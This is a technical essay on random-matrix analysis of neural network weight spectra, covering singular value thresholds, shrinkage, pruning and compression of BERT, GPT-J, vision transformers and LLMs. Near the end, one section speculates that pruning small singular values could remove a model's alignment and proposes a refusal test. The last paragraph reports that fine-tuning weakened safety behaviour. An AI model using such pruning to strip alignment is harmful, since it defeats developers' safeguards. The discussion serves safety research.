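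This is better evidence than a count-matched ablation of the full weights, because the removal leaves the random starting matrix intact and the directions outside the bulk keep their advantage after energy matching. However, it applies only to what training added in these fairly small networks, not to everything a network depends on. The control also included only as many bulk directions as there were directions outside the bulk, so the many remaining bulk changes could still matter together.

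An ablation can show that a model needs a group of directions, if removing them does more harm than a matched control. It can also show that a model can do a particular task without them when the rest of its weights are left in place. Neither result shows whether the directions are random, because the frozen layers were necessary despite being random, and the directions that stored wrong labels were learned but didn't help on new images.

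A researcher could test whether the specific content of a needed bulk matters by replacing it with new noise that has the same singular values, then retraining only the later layers. If performance recovers, the network needed some input from those directions, but the particular random numbers were probably arbitrary. If it doesn't, the old bulk probably contained something learned that the later layers couldn't replace. Recovery would still be ambiguous if the later layers had enough capacity to relearn the missing content, so the researcher should also run the same retraining on a network whose bulk is known to be random, such as the one with frozen layers.

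## Why the smallest singular values can matter

Compression methods based on the singular value decomposition delete the smallest singular values first, because this changes the matrix less than deleting the same number of larger ones. But a small change to the matrix can still change the layer's output a lot. In some transformer matrices, both the smallest and the largest singular values depart from the random prediction, and deleting the smallest does more harm than deleting larger values from the bulk.

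### Singular values below the lower edge

BERT's up projections are 3,072 by 768, so they have the same aspect ratio as the key matrix of LLaMA-3-8B ($q = 1/4$) and the same noise edges, 0.5 and 1.5. A singular value of 0.3 is below the lower edge, so it is evidence against randomness.

Adding an ordinary spike can't produce such a value. When a learned direction is independent of the noise, the BBP formulas allow outliers only above the bulk. A singular value falls below the lower edge when training weakens the response that the random weights already had to some input direction. Suppose training shrinks the response to a unit vector $v$ to a fraction $c$ of its usual size. The theory of covariance matrices then puts the smallest singular value at

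$$s = c\,\sqrt{1 - \frac{q}{1-c^2}}$$

provided that $c^2$ is below $1-\sqrt{q}$. For BERT's up projection, this means $c < 0.71$. Halving the response ($c = 0.5$) gives a singular value of 0.41, whose vector has a squared overlap of 0.83 with $v$. Reducing the response by only a fifth leaves no outlier.

For a square matrix, the condition becomes $c^2 < 0$, so suppressing a single direction never produces an outlier. BERT's query and key matrices are 768 by 768, so any evidence of suppression in them must come from the singular vectors.

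Overestimating the noise scale raises both edges of the predicted noise spectrum, which hides real outliers at the top and creates false ones at the bottom. If the estimate is 20% too high, the predicted lower edge for the up projection moves from 0.5 to 0.6, and about 50 of its 768 singular values would fall below that edge even if the matrix were pure noise.

Unequal coordinate scales can do the same. If the weights on one residual-stream dimension are a third of the usual size, a random matrix of this shape has a singular value of about 0.28. The earlier checks for coordinate scale and normalization factors are therefore needed for the smallest singular values too.

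### How much the output changes

For an input $x$, the matrix produces

$$Wx = \sum_i s_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i$$

Deleting direction $i$ changes this output by a vector of length $s_i\,|v_i\cdot x|$. The damage depends on both the singular value $s_i$ and the size of the activation $x$ along the singular vector $v_i$, but the weights determine only the singular value.

The two-by-two matrix from the start has singular values 10 and 5, with input directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The input (3.8, −1.6) has a component of 1 along the first direction and 4 along the second, so the output is (10, 20). Deleting the smaller singular value changes the output by 20, compared with 10 for deleting the larger one.

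Averaged over many inputs, the squared change is

$$s_i^2\; v_i^T F\, v_i, \qquad F = \text{average of } xx^T$$

A direction with singular value 0.4 matters as much as one with 1.2 if the typical activation along it is three times as large. Differences of that size are common in language models. In XLNet's final layer, for example, one dimension averages 180, while the others are mostly within one or two units of zero.

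When the activation along $v_i$ is nearly constant, as in that XLNet dimension, deleting the direction mostly shifts the output by a fixed amount, which a bias term could restore. Replacing the activation with its average, instead of setting the singular value to zero, measures only the loss of information that varies between inputs.

### How an important singular value can end up small

The final version of the study by Staats and colleagues, published in 2025, proposes a linear random-matrix model to explain how vectors with small singular values can carry more information than those with larger ones. A separate calculation, for a single linear layer trained by gradient descent on squared error, gives one way this can happen. With a small learning rate $\eta$, the weights after $t$ steps are

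$$W_t = W^* + (W_0 - W^*)\,e^{-\eta t F}$$

where $W_0$ is the random starting matrix and $W^*$ is the best linear solution. Training replaces the random weights quickly along directions where the activations are large and slowly elsewhere.

Suppose the matrix has the shape of BERT's up projection, and the mean squared activation is 1,000 times as large along one direction $f$ as along any other.

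1. By the time $\eta t F$ reaches 5 along $f$, only 0.7% of the initial random response to $f$ remains. Along every other direction, 99.5% remains.
2. The learned response to $f$ can be weak, because the activations along it are about 32 times as large as elsewhere. A response of 0.3, in units of the noise scale, already contributes 9.5 to the output, while a typical random direction contributes 1.
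3. The matrix now consists of a random bulk and one direction with $c = 0.3$. Its smallest singular value is 0.26, and the corresponding vector has a squared overlap of 0.96 with $f$.
4. Deleting this smallest singular value typically changes the output by 7.9, compared with about 1.5 for the largest.

If the task doesn't depend on $f$, training drives the response to $f$ to zero. The singular value then lies even further below the edge, but deleting it does no harm because the layer has learned to ignore $f$, so a deletion experiment can't detect this kind of learning. A researcher could instead raise the singular value to an ordinary size, such as 1, and see whether the loss increases.

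### What Staats and colleagues found in transformers

Staats and colleagues compared singular vectors with activations to check whether the departures from randomness correspond to directions in the data. They ran BERT on the training texts of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and computed the matrix $F$ for the input of each layer. (They call $F$ the activation covariance matrix, although the formula doesn't subtract the mean.) For each input singular vector of the weight matrix, they recorded the largest overlap with any eigenvector of $F$.

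In the up projection of BERT's first block, the spectrum had outliers above and below the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. The overlaps were above 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and much lower in between. In 768 dimensions, the largest of 768 random overlaps would be about 0.12, so 0.5 is far too high to be due to chance.

Averaged over BERT's layers, the results differed by kind of matrix:

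| BERT matrix | Spectrum | Overlap with activation directions |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Outliers beyond 3 | High for the largest singular values |
| Up projection | Departs from noise at both ends | High for the smallest singular values |
| Value and attention output | Close to noise, largest values below 2.5 | Low |

The study also covers Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, and the final abstract reports considerable overlap wherever the spectra depart from the random prediction.

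A high overlap doesn't show that a direction is important, because the comparison takes the best match among all the eigenvectors, including those along which the activations hardly vary. Weight decay could produce such matches, because the loss gradient is nearly zero along a direction with little activation and so barely counteracts the decay. The singular value would then be small and its singular vector would align with an eigenvector of $F$, even though removing that direction would barely affect the model. Reporting $v_i^T F v_i$ along with the overlap would distinguish this case from the one in the linear calculation.

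The linear calculation also fits the timing poorly. Staats and colleagues find that the overlap appears late in training, whereas gradient descent learns directions with large activations first. The calculation may be too simple, since language models have many interacting layers and train with adaptive optimizers, but gradual shrinkage by weight decay would explain the late appearance more naturally.

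Ablation is the evidence that small singular values can carry information the model uses. According to the final abstract, zeroing the singular values that depart from the random prediction raised perplexity far more than zeroing values from the bulk. Weight decay on unused directions can't explain this, because removing those directions would hardly change the output.

Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on the BoolQ task with five random seeds, and its accuracy averaged 73.6%. They then removed one tenth of the singular values at a time from one kind of matrix in all layers. For every kind of matrix, removing the largest tenth reduced accuracy the most. For the up projections, removing the smallest tenth also caused a large drop, which is consistent with the non-random singular vectors found in that part of the spectrum.

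Matrix shape probably accounts for part of that drop. In a pure noise matrix, the smallest tenth of the singular values holds about 3% of the energy if the matrix is 3,072 by 768, but only 0.08% if it is square. Removing that tenth would therefore change a random up projection more than a random key matrix. But shape can't explain why the smallest tenth can matter more than tenths with larger singular values. After fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum, according to the final abstract.

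The smallest singular values of the key matrices also had non-random vectors, but removing these values had no significant effect on BoolQ. Removing them did affect performance on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so testing on one task can miss directions that matter on another.

### The dispute over removing small values

Two earlier papers had reached apparently opposite conclusions. In *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on STS-B, a task that involves rating the similarity of sentence pairs. They split each layer's singular values into ten groups by size and removed one group at a time from all layers. Removing the group with the smallest values hurt performance as much as removing the group with the second-largest values.

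In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found that removing small singular values could improve a model. They replaced one matrix of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J with a low-rank version, without further training. Accuracy on CounterFact, a test of factual recall, rose from 13.3% to 24.1%.

Staats and colleagues attribute the disagreement to whether the singular values were removed before or after fine-tuning. They removed different tenths of the singular values from all of BERT's matrices except the embeddings. When they removed the smallest tenth first and then fine-tuned on BoolQ, accuracy stayed within the range of the five unmodified runs. When they fine-tuned first, removing the smallest tenth reduced accuracy significantly. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly affects the smallest singular values and their vectors, which would explain why Hsu and colleagues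 found them essential in a fine-tuned model and Sharma and colleagues found them dispensable in one that had not been fine-tuned.

A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning after singular values are removed repairs the damage. Hsu and colleagues showed how effective this repair can be. They kept only the largest third of the singular values in fine-tuned BERT models, then measured performance before and after a second round of fine-tuning.

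| BERT model | STS-B | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Original, fine-tuned | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| Largest third kept | 26.8 | 42.9 |
| Largest third kept, then fine-tuned again | 85.7 | 80.1 |
| Importance-weighted truncation | 68.6 | 59.4 |
| Importance-weighted truncation, then fine-tuned again | 87.0 | 82.2 |

Fine-tuning recovered most of the lost performance even after two thirds of the singular values were removed, so it could easily hide the effect of removing one tenth. The perplexity results are also evidence against the timing explanation, since they show that small singular values already matter in pretrained models.

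Hsu and colleagues weight the rows of a matrix by importance before decomposing it. They use squared gradients to estimate how strongly the loss depends on each row, and scale the rows accordingly. Truncation then preserves the rows that matter most to the task. At the same rank, this raised the STS-B score from 26.8 to 68.6 without further training, which means that much of the damage from unweighted truncation came from using singular values to measure importance.

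Timing can't explain the results of Sharma and colleagues either, because the effect varied within a single model that was never fine-tuned. Reducing the rank of GPT-J's feed-forward matrices did harm in the early layers and began to help only around layer 20. Attention matrices showed little gain. Even the successful reductions slightly worsened GPT-J's perplexity on its training data, from 4.8 to 5.0 for the up projection and 4.9 for the down projection.

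Besides their timing, the two experiments differed in which matrices they truncated and how heavily. Hsu and colleagues removed the same tenth of the singular values from every layer at once and measured the combined effect. Sharma and colleagues searched for the matrix and the degree of reduction that helped most, and often removed well over 90% of that matrix's singular values. Heavily truncating a few matrices can help even if removing the smallest tenth everywhere is harmful.

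Whether the small singular values help also depends on the test. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small singular values of a matrix, the model answered either with frequent words such as "the" or with a wrong answer of the right type. Frequent words are often good guesses in ordinary text, but not when the answer is an uncommon fact. This would explain why removing the small singular values improved factual recall, mainly for facts that were rare in the training data, while making general prediction slightly worse.

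### What fine-tuning changes

Most comparisons of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning don't show the changes we would expect if it worked mainly by altering the smallest singular values. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports singular-value differences between 0 and 0.005, with no concentration at either end of the spectrum, and contrasts this with the findings of Staats and colleagues. Restoring the original singular values had a negligible effect on performance. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) also found small relative changes at all ranks in most models, although some image models were clear exceptions.

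*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-training rescales singular values almost uniformly. But its scaling factors cover only the largest 90%, so they provide no evidence about the smallest 10%, whose importance is disputed.

These results don't rule out changes to the singular vectors. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that fine-tuning rotates the vectors by large angles while the singular values stay nearly fixed. It argues that rotation is the smaller change because its squared size is of order $\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, but so is the squared size of an order-$\eta$ change in the singular values. A more convincing explanation is that neighbouring singular values in the bulk are so close together that even a small update can mix their vectors thoroughly, whether or not it contains anything specific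 to those directions.

A better test would undo only the part of the fine-tuning change that involves the tenth of the original directions with the smallest singular values, as Kallel and colleagues did for changes outside the bulk. The control would undo an equally large part of the change elsewhere. If fine-tuning is concentrated in the directions with the smallest singular values, undoing that part should remove more of the new skill than the control does.

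### Whether pruning could remove alignment

Staats and colleagues suggest, based on the BoolQ experiment, that the smallest singular values may also encode the effects of alignment, the training that makes a model follow its developers' intentions. If so, pruning an aligned model could undo its alignment. They add that alignment can worsen performance on some tasks, which might explain why Sharma and colleagues saw improvements after removing small values.

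The experiment doesn't test this claim about alignment, because it measured how accurately a fine-tuned BERT answered yes-or-no questions, not whether an aligned model kept refusing harmful requests or behaving honestly. Lost alignment also can't explain the gains in GPT-J, which had been pretrained on text but had no alignment training. The abstract of the final version of Staats and colleagues' paper doesn't mention alignment.

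The concern is still reasonable, because a compressed model might keep its benchmark scores while losing behaviour that the benchmarks don't cover. A test would remove the smallest singular values from a chat model and measure both refusals and ordinary capabilities, with the removal of an equal amount of energy from the bulk as a control. If removing the smallest values reduced refusals much more than capabilities, and the control did not, the small directions would have a special role in alignment.

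### The smallest directions of the output matrix

The closest independent support from 2026 is *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026), which studies a different matrix, the unembedding. This matrix converts the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Only the softmax function follows, turning the logits into probabilities, so no later layer can compensate for a change to the unembedding. This makes the effect of an ablation easier to interpret.

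Xu tested ten pretrained Pythia, Llama and Qwen models on 1,024 web texts. Xu divided the unembedding's singular directions into twenty equal bands and replaced the activation in a band with its average. The controls were changes of the same length within random subspaces. Changing the band with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than the random changes did, as expected. But in every model, it changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much as the random changes did, on average.

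The reason lies in how the two effects count tokens. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in the logit of token $t$, $p_t$ its probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The squared distance the logits move, after removing any shift common to all tokens, is

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2$$

while for small changes, the change in the prediction (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is approximately

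$$K \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'}p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2$$

$D$ counts all pairs of tokens equally, but $K$ depends almost entirely on pairs in which both tokens are plausible. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, raising one logit by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes their probabilities to 73% and 27%. The same change to two tokens with probabilities of one in a million has almost no effect, although $D$ is identical.

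A singular value of the unembedding is small when token vectors across the vocabulary vary little along its direction, but the vectors of the few plausible tokens may still differ along it. Xu measured how much of the squared difference between the two leading tokens' vectors lay in the band with the smallest singular values. The share was several times the 5% expected by chance, but below 5% for two random vocabulary tokens. Making the predictions more uniform also removed the effect, as expected under this explanation.

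The texts varied a lot around this average. The smallest band changed the prediction more than random changes did in only 47% to 68% of the texts, depending on the model, and the tenth of texts with the largest excess accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu also cites earlier studies in which removing these directions at the final layer hardly affected task accuracy or the ranking of the top tokens. These results are compatible with Xu's because accuracy is less sensitive than loss.

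These models had no task-specific fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't be what makes their smallest directions important. The pattern also held in two instruction-tuned models. However, Xu didn't compare the singular values with those of a random matrix, so the experiment supports the claim that small values can matter but doesn't test whether falling below the lower edge identifies which ones do. No published study appears to have repeated the experiments of Staats and colleagues on the matrices inside the transformer blocks.

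Xu also removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the unembedding's directions without retraining. In all ten models, removing the directions with the smallest singular values increased the loss more than removing random directions. When Xu instead ranked the same singular directions by their expected effect on the prediction, estimated from 512 separate texts, removing the lowest-ranked ones increased the loss less than removing random directions in all ten models at 10% and 20%, and in most of them at 5%.

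## Cleaning weight matrices by truncation and shrinkage

Truncation deletes every singular value below the estimated noise edge and keeps the rest unchanged. It isn't the most accurate way to recover the learned part of the matrix, because noise makes every outlier too large, and keeping those just above the edge adds more error than it removes. Even an accurate estimate of the learned part doesn't necessarily make a better network, and experiments testing whether it does have had mixed results.

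### Why the best cut lies above the edge

Take a square matrix with one learned direction of strength $\theta > 1$, in units of the noise scale. Its outlier is at $s = \theta + 1/\theta$, and the squared overlap of each singular vector with the true direction is $1 - 1/\theta^2$. Suppose we keep the observed singular vectors but give them a new singular value $\eta$. The squared difference from the true component, summed over all entries (the squared Frobenius error), is

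$$\theta^2 + \eta^2 - 2\theta\eta\Big(1-\frac{1}{\theta^2}\Big)$$

Deleting the outlier means setting $\eta = 0$, which gives an error of $\theta^2$. Keeping it unchanged means setting $\eta = s$, which gives $2 + 3/\theta^2$. Keeping is better only when $\theta$ is above $\sqrt{3}$, and a spike of that strength produces an outlier at

$$\sqrt{3} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 2.309$$

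The hard threshold of Gavish and Donoho is about 15% above the noise edge at 2. An outlier just beyond the edge comes from a learned spike of strength close to 1, so deleting it leaves a squared error of about 1. Keeping it raises the squared error to about 5, because it adds a component of squared size 4 that is nearly perpendicular to the learned one, and the learned one is still missing.

For the shape of LLaMA-3-8B's key matrix, the threshold is 1.758, compared with an edge of 1.5. If the noise scale is unknown, one can get the threshold by multiplying the median observed singular value by 2.858 for a square matrix or by 1.837 for the key matrix.

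The hard threshold is meant for reconstructing the signal, not detecting it. An outlier at 2.2 in a large square matrix is strong evidence against pure noise, even though deleting it gives a better estimate of the signal. Nishikawa and colleagues prefer the edge with a Tracy–Widom correction, arguing that noise in finite matrices may exceed Gavish and Donoho's hard threshold and be mistaken for signal. With the same noise estimate, however, the hard threshold is stricter. For a 512 by 512 matrix, it is 2.309, compared with 2.010 for the corrected edge at the 95% level.

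### Optimal shrinkage

Instead of keeping or deleting each outlier, we can choose the $\eta$ that minimizes the error above. The minimum is at $\eta = \theta - 1/\theta$, which in terms of the observed singular value is

$$\eta(s) = \sqrt{s^2 - 4}$$

for $s$ above 2, and zero otherwise. For other shapes, the rule is

$$\eta(s) = \frac{1}{s}\sqrt{(s^2 - q - 1)^2 - 4q}$$

above the edge. Gavish and Donoho (2014), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values*, show that no other continuous rule that adjusts each singular value separately has a lower Frobenius error in the large-matrix limit, whatever the strengths of the spikes. The result assumes a fixed number of spikes.

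Here is the rule applied to three outliers in a square matrix, with the error from each way of treating them:

| Observed value | True strength | Shrunken value | Error if deleted | Error if kept unchanged | Error if reset to true strength | Error if shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.37 | 0.64 | 1.88 | 3.60 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 3.46 | 13.93 | 2.22 | 2.00 | 1.93 |

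The best singular value is below the true strength because the observed singular vectors point partly in the wrong direction, and a smaller value reduces the resulting error. At 2.1, even resetting the outlier to its true strength is slightly worse than deleting it. At 4, the three ways of keeping the direction give similar results.

The worst-case error per spike is 2 for optimal shrinkage, 3 for the hard threshold, and 5 for a cut just above the edge. Soft thresholding has a worst-case error of 6 because it subtracts 2 from every outlier, even for strong directions that need almost no correction.

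Leeb (2020), in *Optimal singular value shrinkage for operator norm loss*, emphasizes that the best rule depends on how one measures the error. For a square matrix, resetting each outlier to its true strength is the best rule for minimizing the largest error in any single direction.

### Filtering out memorized labels

In their 2022 study of image classifiers, Staats and colleagues lowered the singular values above a fitted Marchenko–Pastur edge to their estimated true strengths, then deleted singular values in order of their original rank, starting with the smallest. The original order matters because some of the lowered values end up below bulk values that the algorithm deletes.

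The preprint's formula for the shift is missing a factor. As written, it would raise an outlier from 2.5 to 2.83, but the paper's plot shows the values moving down, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

They tested the method on fully connected networks trained with 0% to 80% of the labels shuffled, using ten random seeds. Working from the last hidden layer to the first, they deleted the number of singular values that gave the highest accuracy on 2,000 held-out images. In the first two layers they also tried the shift and kept it if it helped. They measured accuracy on another 8,000 images.

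Accuracy rose by about 1% with 20% label noise and by more with noisier labels, up to 6%. Networks trained for much longer gained no accuracy. For the pretrained image classifier VGG19, filtering the first two layers raised accuracy by 0.3% on the images used for tuning but not on the test images. Shifting singular values in the last layers could lower accuracy.

Random matrix theory played a limited part in these gains. It determined which singular values to shift and by how much, but labelled images determined how much to delete. The filter also helped by removing wrong labels the network had memorized, which are learned content rather than random noise. A network trained on clean data has far fewer memorized errors to remove.

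### Thresholds in image classifiers

Leonid Berlyand and colleagues prune during training, so later steps can repair the damage. As Nishikawa and colleagues describe it, their 2024 method uses Gaussian broadening to estimate the Marchenko–Pastur edge and removes the singular values below it.

Nishikawa and colleagues found little difference between Gaussian broadening and BEMA. These are some of their counts for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

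| Layer | Singular values | Outliers, BEMA | Outliers, broadening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, second layer | 512 | 95 | 112 |
| LeNet, second convolutional layer | 250 | 51 | 54 |
| AlexNet, third convolutional layer | 576 | 85 | 89 |
| AlexNet, fifth convolutional layer | 768 | 49 | 44 |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |

In AlexNet's first two fully connected layers, both methods found 10 or 11 outliers, whether the network classified photographs or handwritten digits. Both tasks have ten classes, so the outliers may largely reflect the distinctions between classes.

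They judged a threshold without test data by using the weighted average of estimated overlaps described earlier. As they varied the number of singular values kept in a layer, the correlation between this score and test accuracy averaged between 0.85 and 0.93, depending on the network and data set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy generally rises as a layer keeps more singular values, so any score that also rises will correlate with it.

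Truncating every layer of LeNet gave 76.3% accuracy with either threshold. Choosing the higher-scoring threshold for each layer gave 76.4% accuracy and 69.2% compression. An earlier method that learns the rank of each layer reached 72.6% accuracy and 32.0% compression.

Truncation can also do harm. A digit classifier trained with large batches had only a few outliers in its first layer, and removing the singular values inside the bulk lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 94.2%. Some of what the layer had learned was probably too weak to produce outliers.

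### Marchenko–Pastur pruning of vision transformers

In June 2026, Berlyand and three colleagues applied the theory to larger models in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution*. They removed individual weights from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs with 85.11% accuracy, and briefly fine-tuned the model after each round of pruning.

| Method | 30% of weights removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
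|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the smallest weights | 84.46% | 81.67% | 67.44% |
| Remove the part below the edge | 84.55% | 82.57% | 71.53% |
| Sparsify, estimate, restore | 84.55% | 83.27% | 77.94% |
| Smallest weights first, then restore | 84.64% | 83.37% | 78.01% |

The second method uses the Marchenko–Pastur edge directly. It beats removing the smallest weights under heavy pruning, but Berlyand and colleagues consider it too coarse for vision transformers and do not claim that everything below the edge is noise. The third method first removes too many weights, using the Marchenko–Pastur fit to decide how much each layer can lose, and then restores the most useful ones. At 70% pruning, it gains 6.4 points over the direct cut. The comparison doesn't include a method that restores weights without the fit, so it doesn't show how much of this gain comes from random matrix theory.

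Removing scattered weights doesn't necessarily make a model faster, but some graphics processors can exploit a pattern that keeps two of every four weights. Combined with merging similar image patches, this pattern reduced the model's arithmetic by about 60% and made it 1.39 times as fast, with 83.41% accuracy. Choosing the weights by size alone gave 82.92% accuracy with the same pattern and speed.

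The paper also gives a theoretical reason to remove the noise. It writes the matrix as $S + R$, where $R$ is the part to remove. Removing $R$ lowers the weight-decay penalty in proportion to the sum of the squared entries of $R$. If $R$ is Gaussian and independent of the rest of the network, its output is spread thinly over all the coordinates of a wide layer, so removing it barely changes the predictions. Removing $R$ therefore lowers the regularized loss, so a network that has fully minimized this loss cannot contain such noise.

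Real networks keep a bulk even after long training, so at least one of the assumptions must fail for them. Training may never settle at a minimum, since random updates keep adding noise. The rest of the network may also have adapted to the bulk, as it did in the frozen-layer experiment. The argument also depends on how much later layers amplify a small change, which Berlyand and colleagues have not estimated for transformers.

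### When the signal has high rank

The hard threshold and the shrinkage formula both assume that learned directions are few. Landau, Mel and Ganguli derived optimal estimators for larger numbers of directions in their work on the extensive spike model. For a large square matrix with Gaussian noise, the best new value for $s_i$ is

$$\eta_i = s_i - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{s_i}{s_i^2 - s_j^2}$$

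Each term in the sum corrects for the repulsion from one other singular value. In practice, one has to smooth the sum because nearby singular values make individual terms very large. If a single outlier lies above a pure noise bulk, the formula reduces to $\sqrt{s^2-4}$.

The two formulas give different results in the earlier example of 400 directions of strength 3, whose outliers spread from 2.89 to 3.73. The high-rank formula shrinks an outlier at 2.95 to 2.65 and one at 3.7 to 2.73. These results are nearly equal, as they should be, because all the directions have the same strength. The single-spike formula shrinks the same two outliers to 2.17 and 3.11.

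If the learned part has a spectrum like that of a Gaussian random matrix, as a large store of weak associations can, the best estimate shrinks the singular values without removing any. When signal and noise have equal variance, the formula halves every singular value. But the spectrum alone is not enough to tell that half of the variance is signal, and a median-based estimate of the noise would count the whole matrix as noise. This kind of cleaning therefore needs a noise scale obtained from something other than the spectrum.

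Denoising can fail to help even when the noise is known exactly. Private training deliberately adds Gaussian noise to the gradients to protect the training data. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) found that denoising these gradients did not always bring them closer to the originals. When no singular value clears the edge, the optimal low-rank estimate is zero, even though the gradient still contains useful information. The paper's method therefore denoises a layer only if its largest singular value exceeds the edge by at least 2%.

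### Weighting by activations

The goal of denoising is to recover a hypothetical matrix without noise, whereas compression is meant to preserve the model's behavior while storing fewer numbers. If later layers depend on the random part of the matrix, the compressed model has to preserve the effects of that part too.

For compression, the error that matters is the change in the layer's output, which depends on the activations as well as the weights. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) describes the standard way to take account of this:

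1. Run the model on sample texts and compute $F$, the average of $xx^T$ over the layer's inputs.
2. Find a matrix $L$ with $LL^T = F$.
3. Decompose $WL$ instead of $W$, and keep its largest singular values.
4. Multiply the result by $L^{-1}$.

Deleting a singular value of $WL$ changes the average squared output by exactly the square of that value. Suppose the inputs to the two-by-two matrix from the start are typically four times as large along its second direction as along its first. The singular values 10 and 5 then become 10 and 20, so truncation keeps the second direction, which it would otherwise have deleted.

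*Swift-SVD* (2026) reaches the same optimum without inverting $L$. It computes the layer's outputs on the sample texts, finds their strongest directions, and projects the weights onto those directions.

The Marchenko–Pastur edge doesn't apply to $WL$, because multiplying by $L$ makes the noise entries correlated and gives them unequal variances. A researcher could estimate a new edge by simulation, multiplying Gaussian matrices by the same $L$.

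*Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (Khilar, 2026) shows that a compression method can have less error in the weights and still perform worse. Khilar compressed the attention-output matrices of Pythia-1.4B to a quarter of their dimensions in two ways. A method that chose the directions of all layers jointly had 37% less error in the weights than SVD-LLM, which weights each layer by its activations. But the joint method's perplexity was 159, compared with 50 for SVD-LLM, and its error in the layers' outputs was three times as large, in line with the difference in perplexity.

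Even with activation weighting, truncation can greatly increase a model's perplexity. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) reports that SVD-LLM, which uses this weighting, raised Mistral-7B's perplexity from 5.24 to 87.2 when it kept 60% of the parameters. AIR, which also considers how strongly each weight influences the loss, raised it to 60. Hsu and colleagues' importance weighting, which had worked well on BERT, did worse than plain truncation in these tests.

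Errors in different matrices also interact. For LLaMA-7B at 60% compression, *Per-Matrix Optimality Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a perplexity of 42.1 after optimizing each matrix separately, 19.1 after optimizing whole blocks, and 11.4 after optimizing the full model.

### Do noise thresholds work better on language models?

No published study appears to have compared noise-based thresholds with activation-weighted truncation on the weights of a language model. There is reason to doubt that noise thresholds would do better, because any hard threshold keeps the largest singular values and so produces the same matrix as plain truncation to the same number of directions. Random matrix theory can therefore change only how many directions each matrix keeps, whereas activation weighting chooses the directions that minimize output error on the sample texts.

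Noise thresholds could still help divide a parameter budget between layers, much as Berlyand and colleagues used them in vision transformers. Another option is to apply the noise test to the activations. Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, looks for outliers in the spectrum of a network's activations and projects the network onto the corresponding directions. Ettori then trains the smaller network to imitate the original, which helps preserve accuracy.

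A noise threshold has worked better on the changes made by fine-tuning. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) subtract a model's pretrained weights from its fine-tuned weights, apply Gavish and Donoho's threshold to the difference, and add what remains to the pretrained weights. This requires no data or further training. The low-rank assumption is more plausible for the difference than for a full weight matrix. Deleting part of the difference also returns the affected weights to their pretrained values, so later layers keep the random directions they may depend on.

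Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 resulting scores, 30 had fallen by at least three points and 55 had risen by at least three. They compared their method with WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

| Measure | Hard threshold | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|
| Lost performance recovered | 80.9% | 76.3% |
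| Gains on other benchmarks preserved | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Accuracy on the fine-tuning task retained | 97.3% | 97.5% |

WiSE-FT scales down the whole change evenly, so this comparison suggests that the components of the change with large singular values contain more of the useful part. The components with small singular values may still include learned changes that help with the fine-tuning task but interfere with other skills, so the comparison doesn't show that they are noise.

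The threshold also restored safety behaviour that fine-tuning had weakened. Both models were aligned before fine-tuning, and the threshold removed only part of what fine-tuning had changed, so this result is consistent with the concern that pruning an aligned model could remove its alignment.
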